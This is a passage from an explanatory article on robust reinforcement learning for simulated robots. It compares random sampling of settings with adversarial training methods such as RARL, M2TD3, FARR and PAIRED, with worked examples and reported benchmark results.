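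Training on hard settings can even help with easy ones. Mehta and colleagues found that their method was also more consistent than uniform sampling on the default setting in the spacecraft and arm tasks, and in another where an arm pushes a puck. In the puck task, the uniformly trained agent learned to handle the default setting but later lost that ability.

The losses were larger when Xu and colleagues varied seven parameters on four simulated robots. EPOpt's average return was 29% below that of uniform sampling on the half-cheetah, 25% below on the ant and 7% below on a two-legged walker, but 29% above on the hopper. Xu and colleagues' own method beat uniform sampling on all four robots, but its margin on the half-cheetah and the ant was less than 4%, which is small compared with the spread of the results. These are averages over 1,000 random test settings, so we can't tell from them whether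 EPOpt did worse mainly on easy settings or learned less overall because it discarded most of its data.

Training on one group of settings helps on another only if the same change to the policy improves the return on both. Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers. Raising the first by 1 adds 1 to the return on easy settings and subtracts 0.5 on hard ones. Raising the second by 1 adds 1 on hard settings and has no effect on easy ones. A gradient step on the hard settings alone lowers the first number by 0.5 and raises the second by 1, which increases the return on hard settings by 1.25 but reduces it on easy ones by 0.5. Averaging that step with the gradient step for easy settings raises the two numbers by 0.25 and 0.5, which increases the return by 0.25 on easy settings and 0.375 on hard ones.

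EPOpt limits the damage because it ranks the episodes again in every round. If the agent forgets how to handle an easy setting, episodes from that setting eventually fall into the worst tenth, and the agent trains on them again. But performance can drop a lot before that happens. In the warehouse example, a robot's return on dry floors could fall from 100 to 50 without those episodes ever ranking among the worst.

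Jiang and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping some easy settings in every update. They score each setting as

(average return) − κ · (distance from the worst setting),

and train on every setting that scores at least as high as the worst one, where κ is a constant that the designers choose. Suppose the worst return is 500, at a torso mass of 9, and κ is 400. A hopper of mass 6 with a return of 3,000 scores 1,800 and stays in. One of mass 8.5 with a return of 600 scores 400 and drops out. The agent therefore trains on the worst setting together with those it handles well, and skips some that are merely poor. Jiang and colleagues report that this generally improved both the average and the worst case on six simulated robot tasks, compared with random sampling and with a version of EPOpt.

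## What happens when an adversary chooses the settings?

EPOpt and similar methods use a fixed rule to choose which settings or episodes the agent trains on more. Another approach leaves that choice to an adversary, a second learner that gains whatever reward the agent loses. With the same amount of simulated training, adversarial methods have often produced better worst-case returns than random sampling, though usually with lower average returns. But adversarial training is harder to keep stable, and random sampling has done better on several tasks, including those where the parameters varied little.

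### A game between two learners

Pinto and colleagues describe training as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. At each step, both players observe the state. The agent picks an action using its policy π, the adversary picks a disturbance using its own policy ν, and the simulator computes the next state from both. If the agent receives a reward of r, the adversary receives −r. Writing R(π, ν) for the agent's expected return, the agent's problem is

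max over π of min over ν of R(π, ν).

Their method, Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), looks for an approximate solution. It starts with two randomly initialised neural networks and repeats two phases:

1. Freeze the adversary and train the agent for several updates.
2. Freeze the agent and train the adversary for several updates.

The adversary has to keep learning because the agent could otherwise learn to exploit the habits of one fixed opponent.

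The disturbances are forces applied to chosen parts of the robot's body, and they stand in for errors in mass or friction. For example, the adversary pushes the hopper's foot, or the half-cheetah's torso and both feet. Mass and friction keep their default values throughout training. The adversary learned forces that made physical sense. It pushed against the hopper's forward motion while the robot was in the air, then counteracted gravity and reduced friction while the foot was on the ground.

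A trained adversary produces bad episodes directly, whereas EPOpt finds them by sampling. The designers choose the largest force the adversary may use, instead of the fraction ε of episodes to keep.

### The 2017 results

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated tasks, training 50 policies per task from different random starting points. They compared it with using only trust region policy optimisation, the algorithm that trained the single-mass hoppers. The table shows the average return of the best policy from each method, with no disturbances or parameter changes.

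| Task | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

In the nominal simulator, training against an adversary never lowered the best policies' return by more than about 1%, and it raised the return by 7% on the half-cheetah and 8% on the walker. When the team changed the mass or friction after training, the RARL policies also performed better than the ordinary ones. Training against adversarial forces therefore gave some protection against errors in mass and friction, even though neither had varied during training.

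However, ordinary training at one mass and one friction is a weak baseline, as the hopper results showed. Beating it does not show that an adversary works better than varying the mass at random. In *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019) criticised the field for relying on such comparisons, because ordinary algorithms are not trained for robustness. They also found that RARL outperformed some later methods.

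### Constant errors and changing forces

RARL's adversary can change its force at every step, but a robot's mass stays the same throughout an episode. The load on a springy mount from an earlier section shows how much this can matter. Suppose an adversary may push the 4-kilogram load with up to 10 newtons. A constant push shifts the load's resting position by 10/400 metres, or 2.5 centimetres. If the adversary instead keeps reversing its push so that it always acts in the direction of motion, the load eventually swings by about

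4 × 10/(π × 4 × 10) metres,

or 32 centimetres. (The 4 and 10 in the denominator are the damping and the natural frequency.) An agent that has to survive this swing may give up speed to guard against something that no constant force of the same strength could do.

Letting the adversary change parameters at every step is too pessimistic for the same reason, as in the example of the crate that was sticky at rest and slippery in motion. It also removes the benefit of memory, because what the agent learns about friction at one step may be wrong at the next.

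Step-by-step adversaries remain common partly because they make the mathematics easier. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) explains that under rectangularity, the worst constant environment is as bad as the worst changing one for any policy without memory. Simulated robots do not satisfy rectangularity because their states share parameters. A step-by-step adversary can still be the right choice for disturbances that change quickly, such as gusts of wind.

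In 2022, Tanabe, Sato and colleagues compared the two assumptions in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, using 19 simulated robot tasks with parameters that stayed constant during each test episode. Both methods used the same learning algorithm. The method that assumed a constant setting had the better worst-case return on 17 tasks, and on one half-cheetah task it scored 2,240, compared with −130 for the other. The methods also search for bad settings in different ways, so excessive pessimism may not explain the whole difference.

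### Several candidates for the worst setting

M2TD3, the main method of Tanabe and colleagues, searches for the worst constant setting while the agent is learning. It extends TD3, a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a critic, which is a network that predicts future return. In M2TD3, the critic also takes the parameter setting θ as input and predicts the return Q(s, a, θ). The algorithm can then calculate which small change in θ would lower the predicted return most. The policy never receives θ.

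M2TD3 keeps five candidates for the worst setting and repeats these steps:

1. It predicts the policy's return under each candidate.
2. It adjusts the policy to do better under the candidate with the lowest prediction.
3. It moves that candidate a little in the direction that lowers the return.
4. If a candidate comes too close to another, or is rarely the worst, it replaces that candidate with a random setting.

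Early training episodes use settings from the whole parameter space, because the critic can't locate the worst setting without broad experience. Later episodes use settings increasingly close to the candidates for the worst setting.

The policy and the candidate take small steps at the same time, whereas RARL trains one player and then the other. Tanabe and colleagues use a simple function to show how taking turns can go wrong. Suppose the agent chooses x to maximise

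y² − x² + 3xy

and the adversary chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If each player in turn makes its best reply, the agent sets x = 1.5y and the adversary sets y = −1.5x. Starting from x = 1, the adversary picks −1.5, the agent −2.25, the adversary 3.375 and the agent about 5.06, and the numbers keep growing. If both players instead move at once by a tenth of the slope, their distance from the solution shrinks by about 15% per step.

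RARL reduces the danger by making a limited number of updates in each phase instead of finding a best reply. Even so, when Tanabe and colleagues adapted RARL to choose constant parameter settings, it had a lower worst-case return than their own method on all 19 tasks, even though both used the same learning algorithm. Its average return was also poor on some tasks. Unlike this adapted version, the original RARL uses forces and a different learning algorithm. The critic's access to θ and the extra candidates may also explain part of the difference in returns.

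### Adding worst cases one at a time

Zouitine and colleagues avoid the two-player game altogether. Their method, Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), solves a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems:

1. It trains a specialist for one setting, including an estimate Q₁(s, a) of the future return.
2. It builds a policy that picks the action whose lowest estimate across all the specialists so far is highest.
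3. It searches for the setting in which this policy does worst.
4. It trains a specialist for that setting and returns to step 2, stopping when the worst return it finds is close to the predicted one.

After i specialists, the policy's action in state s is therefore the a that maximises

min{ Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a), …, Qᵢ(s, a) }.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east in a strong wind that may come from the north or the south. Suppose, for illustration, that leaning into the wind earns a reward of 10, leaning the wrong way earns 0, and walking carefully earns 6 in either wind. The north-wind specialist leans north and the south-wind specialist leans south. The combined policy uses the lowest estimate for each action, which is 0 for leaning either way and 6 for walking carefully, so it walks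 carefully, which neither specialist would do.

The neural-network version of IWOCS loses some of this ability. Comparing every possible continuous action would be slow, so each specialist proposes one action and the policy takes the proposal with the lowest predicted return. In the wind example, both specialists propose leaning, so the policy has to lean.

IWOCS has a further check that may help the robot. For each specialist, it trains a network to predict the next state, and it ignores the specialist whenever that network's latest prediction was too inaccurate. If no specialist remains, it uses a policy trained by random sampling. Zouitine and colleagues added the check to avoid relying on specialists in unfamiliar states, but it may also reveal the wind direction, because predictions learned in a north wind should be inaccurate in a south wind. If so, the finished agent can adapt in a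 way that a single policy without memory cannot.

### Overfitting to one adversary

An agent can do well against the adversary it was trained against and still not be robust. Vinitsky and colleagues studied adversaries that add a disturbance of up to 0.25 to each of the agent's commands, which range from −1 to 1. They trained several agents, each with its own adversary, and then tested the agents against each other's adversaries. The agents had high returns against their own adversaries but did very badly against the others, even though the limit on the disturbance was the same for all of them.

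The windy walk suggests a reason. If the adversary always blows from the north, the agent's best reply is to lean north and earn 10. The adversary then switches to the south, the agent's return drops to 0, and the agent learns to lean south. This cycle can repeat indefinitely without the agent learning to walk carefully. Adding random noise to the adversary's force at each step does not help much, because a wind that keeps changing direction roughly cancels out.

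Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train the agent against three or five adversaries, drawing one at random for each episode. With one adversary for each wind direction, leaning earns an average of 5 and walking carefully earns 6, so the agent learns to walk carefully. The method doesn't force the adversaries to differ, but they start from different random networks, and if the agent specialises against one, the others gain by attacking differently. Agents trained against three adversaries generally coped with the swaps.

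On the hopper, robustness improved as the population grew to three adversaries, then generally declined as it grew further. This may be because the total amount of simulation was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population got less training.

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, argue that averaging over the whole population gives too little weight to the strongest adversaries. Their method, ROLAH, trains the agent only against the k adversaries that currently do the most damage, and updates only those adversaries. They tested the method by freezing each finished policy and training new adversaries to defeat it.

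| Normalised return against a new adversary | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| One adversary (RARL) | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Population, averaged | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Worst k of a group (ROLAH) | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Testing an agent against newly trained adversaries is stricter than reporting its return against the ones it trained with. On the walker, training with neither a single adversary nor an averaged population gave any protection against new adversaries. However, some of these results varied widely between runs, and the test adversaries used the same kind of force as those in training.

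### When the search misses the worst case

An adversary's search can show that a policy is fragile but cannot prove it robust, because the search may miss the worst setting. If the lowest return it finds is 60, the true worst case is at most 60 and may be as low as 20.

Methods that follow the slope of the return are especially likely to stop before reaching its lowest point. Suppose the return has a shallow dip to 60 and a deep one to 20, and the slope leads to the shallow dip from 80% of starting points. A single candidate then has a 20% chance of finding the deep dip. The chance that at least one candidate finds it rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) with five independent candidates and 89% with ten.

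Experiments by Tanabe and colleagues fit this account. They trained a controller for an inverted pendulum of uncertain mass. Its average worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. When they used five candidates but did not replace those that were rarely the worst, the return was only 541. The standard errors are roughly 90 to 145, so the difference between five and ten candidates could be due to chance.

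Dong and colleagues prove that a large enough random sample of adversaries would probably include one close to the worst, without using gradients. The sample size needed comes from the same calculation as the 299 random draws earlier. They assume that the chance of a single draw being close enough falls in proportion to the permitted error. This is reasonable for one parameter, but with ten the chance would fall far faster. In practice, ROLAH trains its adversaries instead of drawing them at random.

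IWOCS uses an evolutionary search that tests a batch of settings and concentrates the next batch around the worst ones. It therefore depends less on gradients, but it can still finish with a poor policy. In four of ten runs on a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, the search returned to a setting for which IWOCS already had a specialist policy, and the algorithm stopped with a worst-case return of about 56,700. The other six runs found further bad settings and finished between 68,800 and 74,600. A designer who ran the method only once would have had no obvious sign that it had stopped early.

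### How strong should the adversary be?

Adversarial training is the same as ordinary training when the adversary's strength is zero. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from succeeding.

The return during training is a poor guide to how strong to make the adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a high return may only mean the adversary is weak, and a low return may mean the agent is weak. They chose their training settings by testing the policies on robots with altered mass and friction. Their adversaries never used these parameters, but the researchers still needed a plausible range of masses and frictions for the tests.

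Abdullah and colleagues limit how far the adversary's dynamics can be from those of a reference simulator. They measure this with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the probability of a change multiplied by its size, so the adversary can make small changes often or large ones rarely. They first represented these dynamics with a neural network, but it learned physically meaningless behaviour, such as changing angles without any change in angular velocity. They then let the adversary adjust the simulator's own parameters instead. This keeps the physics valid, but the adversary cannot represent effects the simulator leaves out.

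Some recent methods do without a separately trained opponent. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, study disturbances that change each of the agent's commands by at most ε. Their critic learns to predict

r + γ · min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q(s′, a′ + δ),

where a′ is the policy's next action and δ is the disturbance. The algorithm finds an approximately worst δ by following the critic's slope, so it needs no extra simulation to train an adversary. They prove that an exact version converges. Another number chosen by the designers sets the balance between the nominal and the worst-case return. The disturbance can still change at every step, however, so the method can be too cautious about a constant parameter.

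Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in a Sample-Efficient Setting*, remove the need for a simulator with adjustable parameters. Their algorithm learns a model of the environment from data, then trains a pessimistic copy that makes bad outcomes more likely. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original. In the simplest case, the pessimistic probability of an outcome is proportional to

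p · exp(−η·V),

where p is its original probability, V is the return expected from it and η is the designers' choice of pessimism. Suppose a robot stumbles with probability 10%, which is worth 0, and otherwise stays steady, which is worth 10. The copy raises the probability of a stumble to 23% if η = 0.1 and to 69% if η = 0.3, so the result depends heavily on η. An outcome that the original model considers impossible stays impossible.

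On the hopper, the pessimistic copy mainly made the torso rotate faster and the robot move forward more slowly. Herremans and colleagues report that their algorithm had fewer low-return episodes with pessimism than without it, but sometimes a lower return in the nominal environment. They also report that the pessimistic version matched or beat earlier robust methods with less data.

### Adversaries and random sampling at equal cost

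Tanabe and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of M2TD3 with random sampling. They gave both methods the same number of simulated steps, from 2 million for one uncertain parameter to 5 million for three, and trained ten policies per task. They then tested each policy on a grid with ten values for each parameter. M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return on 13 of the 19 tasks, and random sampling had the higher average return on 13. The table shows some of the results, with the number of uncertain parameters in brackets.

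| Task | Worst case: M2TD3 | Worst case: random | Average: M2TD3 | Average: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (1) | 822 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| Ant (2) | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| Walker (2) | 3,140 | 2,310 | 4,720 | 4,540 |
| Half-cheetah (1) | 3,140 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 5,930 |
| Half-cheetah, narrow range (1) | 5,270 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 8,110 |
| Hopper, narrow range (1) | 2,880 | 3,420 | 2,960 | 3,440 |

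Adversarial training succeeded most clearly on the pendulum. Random sampling produced a policy that worked over most of the parameter's range but did badly at low values, and M2TD3 corrected this without lowering average performance.

When the range was narrow, random sampling produced a better average and a better worst case than M2TD3, so M2TD3 must have failed to find the policy with the best possible worst case. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that performance changes little between settings in a narrow range, so a policy with a good average is likely to have a good worst case too. The adversary then makes training harder without much benefit.

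Even where M2TD3 did better, the adversary may not explain all of the improvement. M2TD3's critic receives the parameter values during training, while the random-sampling agent doesn't use them. A fairer test would give both agents' critics this information.

Zouitine and colleagues ran IWOCS on 11 of these tasks and compared it with published scores for the other methods. They rescaled the worst-case returns so that ordinary training scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. On this scale, IWOCS averaged 1.88 and random sampling 0.70. Much of the lead comes from two hopper tasks, on which IWOCS scored 6.34 and 4.64; without them, the averages are 1.08 and 0.68. Random sampling outperformed IWOCS on 5 of the 11 tasks, including both ant tasks, where extremely low mass and friction may have made the specialists' training data misleading.

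IWOCS trained its policies with the same total of 4 or 5 million steps, but this total does not appear to include the search for bad settings. In a variant that searched a grid, running one 1,000-step episode in each of 1,000 settings would take a million steps per search. The grid variant averaged 2.04, which suggests that the evolutionary search sometimes missed the worst setting.

Vinitsky and colleagues also used the same amount of simulation for both approaches. Their random-sampling agent trained on varied masses and frictions, while the adversaries only disturbed the commands of the agent they trained against. The final tests applied the highest and lowest frictions to different combinations of body parts, which neither approach had included in training. The table reports average returns, not worst cases.

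| Robot | Ordinary training | Random sampling | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Random sampling was the most robust method on the ant by a clear margin and on the hopper by a slight one. On the half-cheetah it was worse than ordinary training, because the policy learned to do well at low friction at the expense of performance at other friction levels. Friction in training ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times the normal value, so it never reached normal friction. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5 instead, random sampling became the most robust method on the half-cheetah too.

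## How can the adversary be kept from choosing impossible settings?

An adversary that gains whatever the agent loses can always win by picking a setting in which no agent could succeed. Designers can prevent this by narrowing the parameter ranges by hand, as Mehta and colleagues did for the spacecraft with weak engines, but this becomes impractical when the adversary controls many parameters. The automatic alternatives are to penalise the adversary for impossible settings, reward it for the agent's regret, or learn from experience which settings are feasible.

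Suppose the warehouse robot may also meet an impassable floor, where every policy scores 0. As with the oil-covered floor, all four policies then tie on their worst case, but their largest regrets do not change. If the adversary chooses the impassable floor in every training episode, the agent scores 0 whatever it does and learns nothing about ice.

If attempting a task lowers the score when it fails, an agent trained on the worst-case objective learns not to try. Suppose each attempt to cross the impassable floor uses battery worth 5 points, while a robot that stays parked scores 0 on every floor. The four original policies now have a worst-case score of −5, so the parked robot ranks above all of them under the worst-case objective. The parked robot's regret on a dry floor is 100.

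### Lava World

Lanier and colleagues built a gridworld, Lava World, that shows this behaviour in a trained agent. It is a five-by-five grid with a platform surrounded by lava. The adversary can place a goal on any square except the agent's starting square. The agent can't see the goal and loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal or has taken 20 steps. If the agent steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is there.

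An adversary that minimises the agent's return learns to put the goal in lava every time. The agent then loses 20 points if it searches the platform for the whole episode, but only 15 if it jumps into the lava, so it learns to jump at once. It jumps even when the goal is on the platform, a few steps away.

Uniform sampling taught the agent the same behaviour, because most of the squares are lava. Suppose that the agent loses 5 points on average by searching when the goal is on the platform and 20 when it is in lava. If a fraction p of the goals is on the platform, searching loses 20 − 15p points on average, which is less than the 15 lost by jumping only if p is above a third. An agent that maximises its mean return is therefore right to jump if more than two thirds of the goals really are in lava. The designers' mistake was to include goals they did not expect the agent to face.

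### Penalising the adversary

The remedy that Lanier and colleagues propose is Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR). The designers choose a threshold λ, and a setting counts as feasible if some policy can reach an expected return of at least λ in it. With J*(θ) as the best achievable return, the adversary's payoff is

−J(π, θ) if J*(θ) ≥ λ, and −C otherwise,

where C is a penalty larger than any return the agent could earn. Every impossible setting is then worse for the adversary than every feasible one. Lanier and colleagues prove that solving this game gives the same result as removing the impossible settings beforehand, although the designers never have to list them.

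In Lava World, λ is −10. The best possible return with a goal in lava is about −15, which is below λ, so the adversary incurs the penalty for choosing one. A goal on the platform is within a few steps of the start, so it counts as feasible.

To find an approximate solution, the method builds up a population of policies and a population of settings. Each round has these steps:

1. Estimate the return of every policy in every setting, and replace the entries for impossible settings with C.
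2. Calculate an equilibrium of the resulting table, which gives each policy and each setting a probability such that neither side could gain by changing its own probabilities.
3. Train a new policy on settings drawn with those probabilities.
4. Draw three new settings at random, and train a separate evaluator policy in each one to estimate J*(θ).
5. Add the new policy and the new settings to the populations.

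The finished agent draws one policy from its population at the start of each episode. This helps in Lava World, where the adversary could hide the goal in the last square searched if the agent always searched in the same order. When Lanier and colleagues instead trained a single agent and a single adversary side by side, the two kept cycling, and the agent's worst average return on platform goals never rose above −9.

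The population method gave the best worst-case return over the platform goals. Rewarding the adversary for regret gave an intermediate result. The adversary then chose mostly platform goals but still some in lava, probably because an agent that searches without finding the goal loses 20 points when it could have lost only 15 by jumping. Lava goals therefore produce some regret even though no policy can do well on them.

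### Three simulated robots

Lanier and colleagues also tested the half-cheetah, the hopper and a two-legged walker. The adversary chose two numbers that determine the distribution of random horizontal forces on the robot's torso. Some choices produce mild pushes in both directions, but others produce nearly the maximum force in one direction at every step, which makes the task virtually impossible.

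To find out which settings were feasible, they laid out a grid of 121 settings for each robot and trained seven policies in each setting, or 847 policies per robot. FARR was not given these results. They used the results only to measure each method's lowest return over the feasible settings, for three values of λ per robot.

The ordinary worst-case adversary consistently picked impossible forces, and agents trained against it failed to learn. FARR's adversary chose settings well inside the feasible region and along its edge, and agents trained against it had the best worst-case returns in most comparisons. But at the highest threshold, regret-based training did about as well on the half-cheetah, as did both regret-based training and random sampling on the hopper. A high threshold leaves only the milder settings, so this result resembles the finding by Tanabe and colleagues that random sampling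 is hard to beat when the range is narrow.

### What the penalty costs

Training evaluator policies takes a lot of compute. Each policy for the half-cheetah trained for 7 million steps, and each round involved training one agent policy and three evaluators. A round therefore took 28 million steps, 21 million of them to decide whether three settings were feasible. A full run on one of the robots took about 72 hours.

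An evaluator can also mistake a feasible setting for an impossible one. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* points out that some settings are learnable only after practice on easier ones, so a policy trained on them from scratch may fail even when success is possible. The method then penalises the adversary for choosing a hard but feasible setting, and the agent may never practise on it.

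Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary finds new settings by random search. After 20 rounds it has tried about 60 settings, and there is a 55% chance that none of them fall in a given region covering 1% of the parameter space. That may be tolerable with two parameters, but with ten, the region of hard settings could be far smaller than 1%.

The designers also have to choose λ, which can change which policy has the best worst case. In the warehouse, the best returns are 100 on dry floors, 60 on wet ones, 30 on ice and 0 on the impassable floor. Setting λ = 20 excludes only the impassable floor, and Cautious has the best worst case. Setting λ = 50 also excludes ice, and Moderate has the best worst case. Setting λ = 70 leaves only dry floors, where Fast is best.

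Lanier and colleagues recommend setting λ to the lowest average return that an optimal agent would get in any condition it will meet after deployment. Some tasks provide this number, for example when completing the task always earns at least a certain reward. When no value is obvious, they argue that tuning one threshold is still easier than tuning the limits of dozens of parameters. This seems right, but a threshold on return excludes hard settings even when they are likely to occur. If ice is common where the robot will work, setting λ to 50 still removes it from training.

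### Paying the adversary for regret

Regret avoids the threshold, since a setting in which nobody can do better than the agent has no regret. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a way to estimate it during training. Their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the agent that the designers want to use. The adversary proposes a setting, both agents run several episodes in it, and the estimated regret is

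(the antagonist's best return) − (the agent's average return).

The adversary and the antagonist work together to raise this number, while the agent tries to lower it. If the adversary proposes an impossible setting, the agent and the antagonist both fail, so the adversary gets no reward.

The adversary also has a reason to start with easy settings. In the maze experiments, an agent that reached the goal after M steps earned a reward of 1 − 0.9·M/T, where T is the step limit. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist earns 0.93 in a maze that takes 20 steps and 0.64 in one that takes 100. If the agent fails in both, the adversary gains more from the shorter maze. Once the agent can solve short mazes, the adversary has to propose longer ones.

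Dennis and colleagues tested the agents in mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a worst-case adversary and 0% for agents trained on random layouts. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 18% of trials, and the other agents never reached it.

Another experiment used the hopper, with an adversary that could apply torque to its joints. Once the adversary became as strong as the robot, the worst-case adversary drove the agent's return to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable, and agents trained with it performed better when masses and frictions changed.

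The estimate has two weaknesses. First, because it subtracts an average from a maximum, it counts luck as regret. If success in some setting is a coin flip that no policy can influence, the best of five episodes is a success 97% of the time and the average is 50%, so the estimated regret averages about 0.47 when the true regret is 0. Second, the estimate depends on the antagonist succeeding. If both agents fail in a feasible setting, the estimated regret is 0, the same as in an impossible one.

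The second problem can prevent learning from the start of training. In a variant that let the adversary fill the whole grid with walls, the agents learned to solve only mazes with paths of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the usual version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained adversary built mostly impossible mazes, so neither agent learned anything and the adversary had no regret signal to learn from. They advise designers to ensure that an adversary choosing at random produces some feasible settings.

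### Does high regret mark the dangerous settings?

Lanier and colleagues object that the settings with the highest regret need not be the hardest. This objection matters most for safety. In the warehouse, an adversary rewarded for regret would train Cautious on dry floors, where it is slow but safe. Continued training could turn Cautious into Steady, which does worse on ice.

The objection is weaker when the reward mainly reflects success or failure. Dennis and colleagues prove that a policy that minimises the largest regret then succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some policy can do so. The proof requires the gap between the lowest return for a success and the highest return for a failure to be larger than the range of returns within either group.

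Two examples show that the other objectives lack this property. In the first, one policy scores 0 in both settings and another scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Only 100 counts as success. Maximising the worst-case score selects the policy that always fails, because its lowest score is 0 rather than −1. In the second example there are five settings. One policy succeeds in all of them with a score of 75, and each of five others scores 100 in four settings and fails with 0 in the remaining one. Each of these five has a mean of 80 under a uniform distribution, so maximising the mean selects a policy that sometimes fails. The reliable policy's largest regret is only 25, compared with 100 for the others.

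The warehouse does not meet the condition if a return below 20 means a broken robot. Successes there range from 20 to 100, so the difference in return between two successes on a dry floor can be larger than the difference between any success and a failure on ice. Designers who want to use regret for safety should therefore make the penalty for failure large compared with the reward for speed.

### Regret that training cannot remove

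Regret compares the agent with a policy that knows the setting, which can be unfair to an agent that does not. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with a goal hidden in one of its two arms. Finding the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. A policy that knows which arm holds the goal earns 1, but an agent that doesn't know can only guess, so it averages 0 and has a regret of 1 whichever arm holds the goal.

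Suppose training also includes ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failure earns 0. Regret in these mazes can't exceed 0.9, so the adversary chooses the T-mazes indefinitely. The agent has nothing left to learn from the T-mazes and rarely or never sees the mazes it could learn to solve. It may therefore be useless in an ordinary maze, even though its largest regret is as small as possible.

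Beukman and colleagues address this by solving a series of games. After the first game, they fix the agent's behaviour for everything it could experience in the T-mazes and remove those mazes from the adversary's options. The agent and a new adversary then train on the remaining settings. Each further game leaves the earlier regrets unchanged and cannot raise the largest regret among the remaining settings. This method clearly outperformed ordinary regret-based training in tests with a lot of irreducible regret. However, continuing until an adversary has sampled every setting is impractical, and Beukman and colleagues present the algorithm as a proof of concept.

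FARR tests whether each setting is feasible separately, so it can't show whether one policy could handle them all. Both T-mazes, for example, are feasible under any λ up to 1 because each has a specialist that earns 1, but no single policy can earn 1 in both without knowing which maze it is in. The same problem arises when a robot must commit to a gait before it has felt the floor.

### Cheaper estimates of regret

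Later methods do without the antagonist by estimating regret from the agent's own episodes. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common estimates. One averages the amounts by which results during an episode exceeded the agent's predictions. The other substitutes the agent's highest return so far in that setting for the best possible return. If the agent has failed every time and predicts another failure, both estimates are zero, even if a better policy could get a high return.

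*No Regrets* (2024) attributes the disappointing results of regret-based training to poor estimates of regret. It instead scores each setting by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A setting where the agent succeeds half the time scores 0.25, and one where it always succeeds or always fails scores 0. On a simulated navigation task, training on high-scoring settings gave better results than earlier methods in the worst fractions of cases and similar average success rates.

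In the experiment, scoring settings by the failure rate, 1 − p, worked about as well as p(1 − p) when training drew only on solvable settings. It performed poorly when unsolvable settings were also possible, because it gave them the highest scores. Knowing which settings were solvable therefore helped a great deal. Scoring by p(1 − p) partly makes up for not knowing this by giving a score of zero to every setting in which the agent always fails, including those it could learn to handle.

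In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) note that earlier guarantees applied only if training converged. They give an algorithm that provably converges, and it outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes another estimate of regret and reports substantial gains over existing estimates.

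### Learning which settings are feasible

Feasibility-Guided Exploration, the method introduced in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, considers only whether the agent stays safe. It relies on the fact that a single safe episode proves a setting is feasible if the environment is deterministic, whereas a failure proves little because the policy may not be good enough yet.

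The method keeps a list of every setting in which the agent has ever stayed safe. It trains a classifier, a neural network that estimates whether a setting is feasible, on a mixture of this list and the latest episodes. For a setting on the list, an ideal classifier would give the estimate

1 − w·(1 − p),

where p is the current policy's chance of staying safe there and w is the share of the training examples for that setting that come from recent episodes. Suppose that the policy has forgotten how to handle the setting, so p = 0, and that w = 0.25. The estimate is then 0.75, and the classifier still counts the setting as feasible because the cut-off is 0.5. For an impossible setting every example is a failure, so the estimate is 0. A feasible setting that the agent has never solved can get a low estimate too.

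The method therefore treats a low estimate as a reason to explore. It draws the settings for training from three distributions:

- 88% of draws come from settings that the classifier does not yet count as feasible.
- 10% come from a store of settings that the agent has solved before but at some point handled badly.
- 2% come from the designers' original distribution.

FARR steers training away from settings that look impossible, whereas this method spends most of its effort on them, and much of that effort can be wasted. In one test task, an object falls past obstacles from a random starting position. The task is easy in 90% of cases, hard in 0.01% and impossible in 9.99%. Once the agent has solved the easy positions, the hard ones make up only 0.1% of the rest. Exploration then reaches the hard positions about nine times as often as uniform sampling from the original distribution would,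 but nearly all the other exploratory episodes start from impossible positions.

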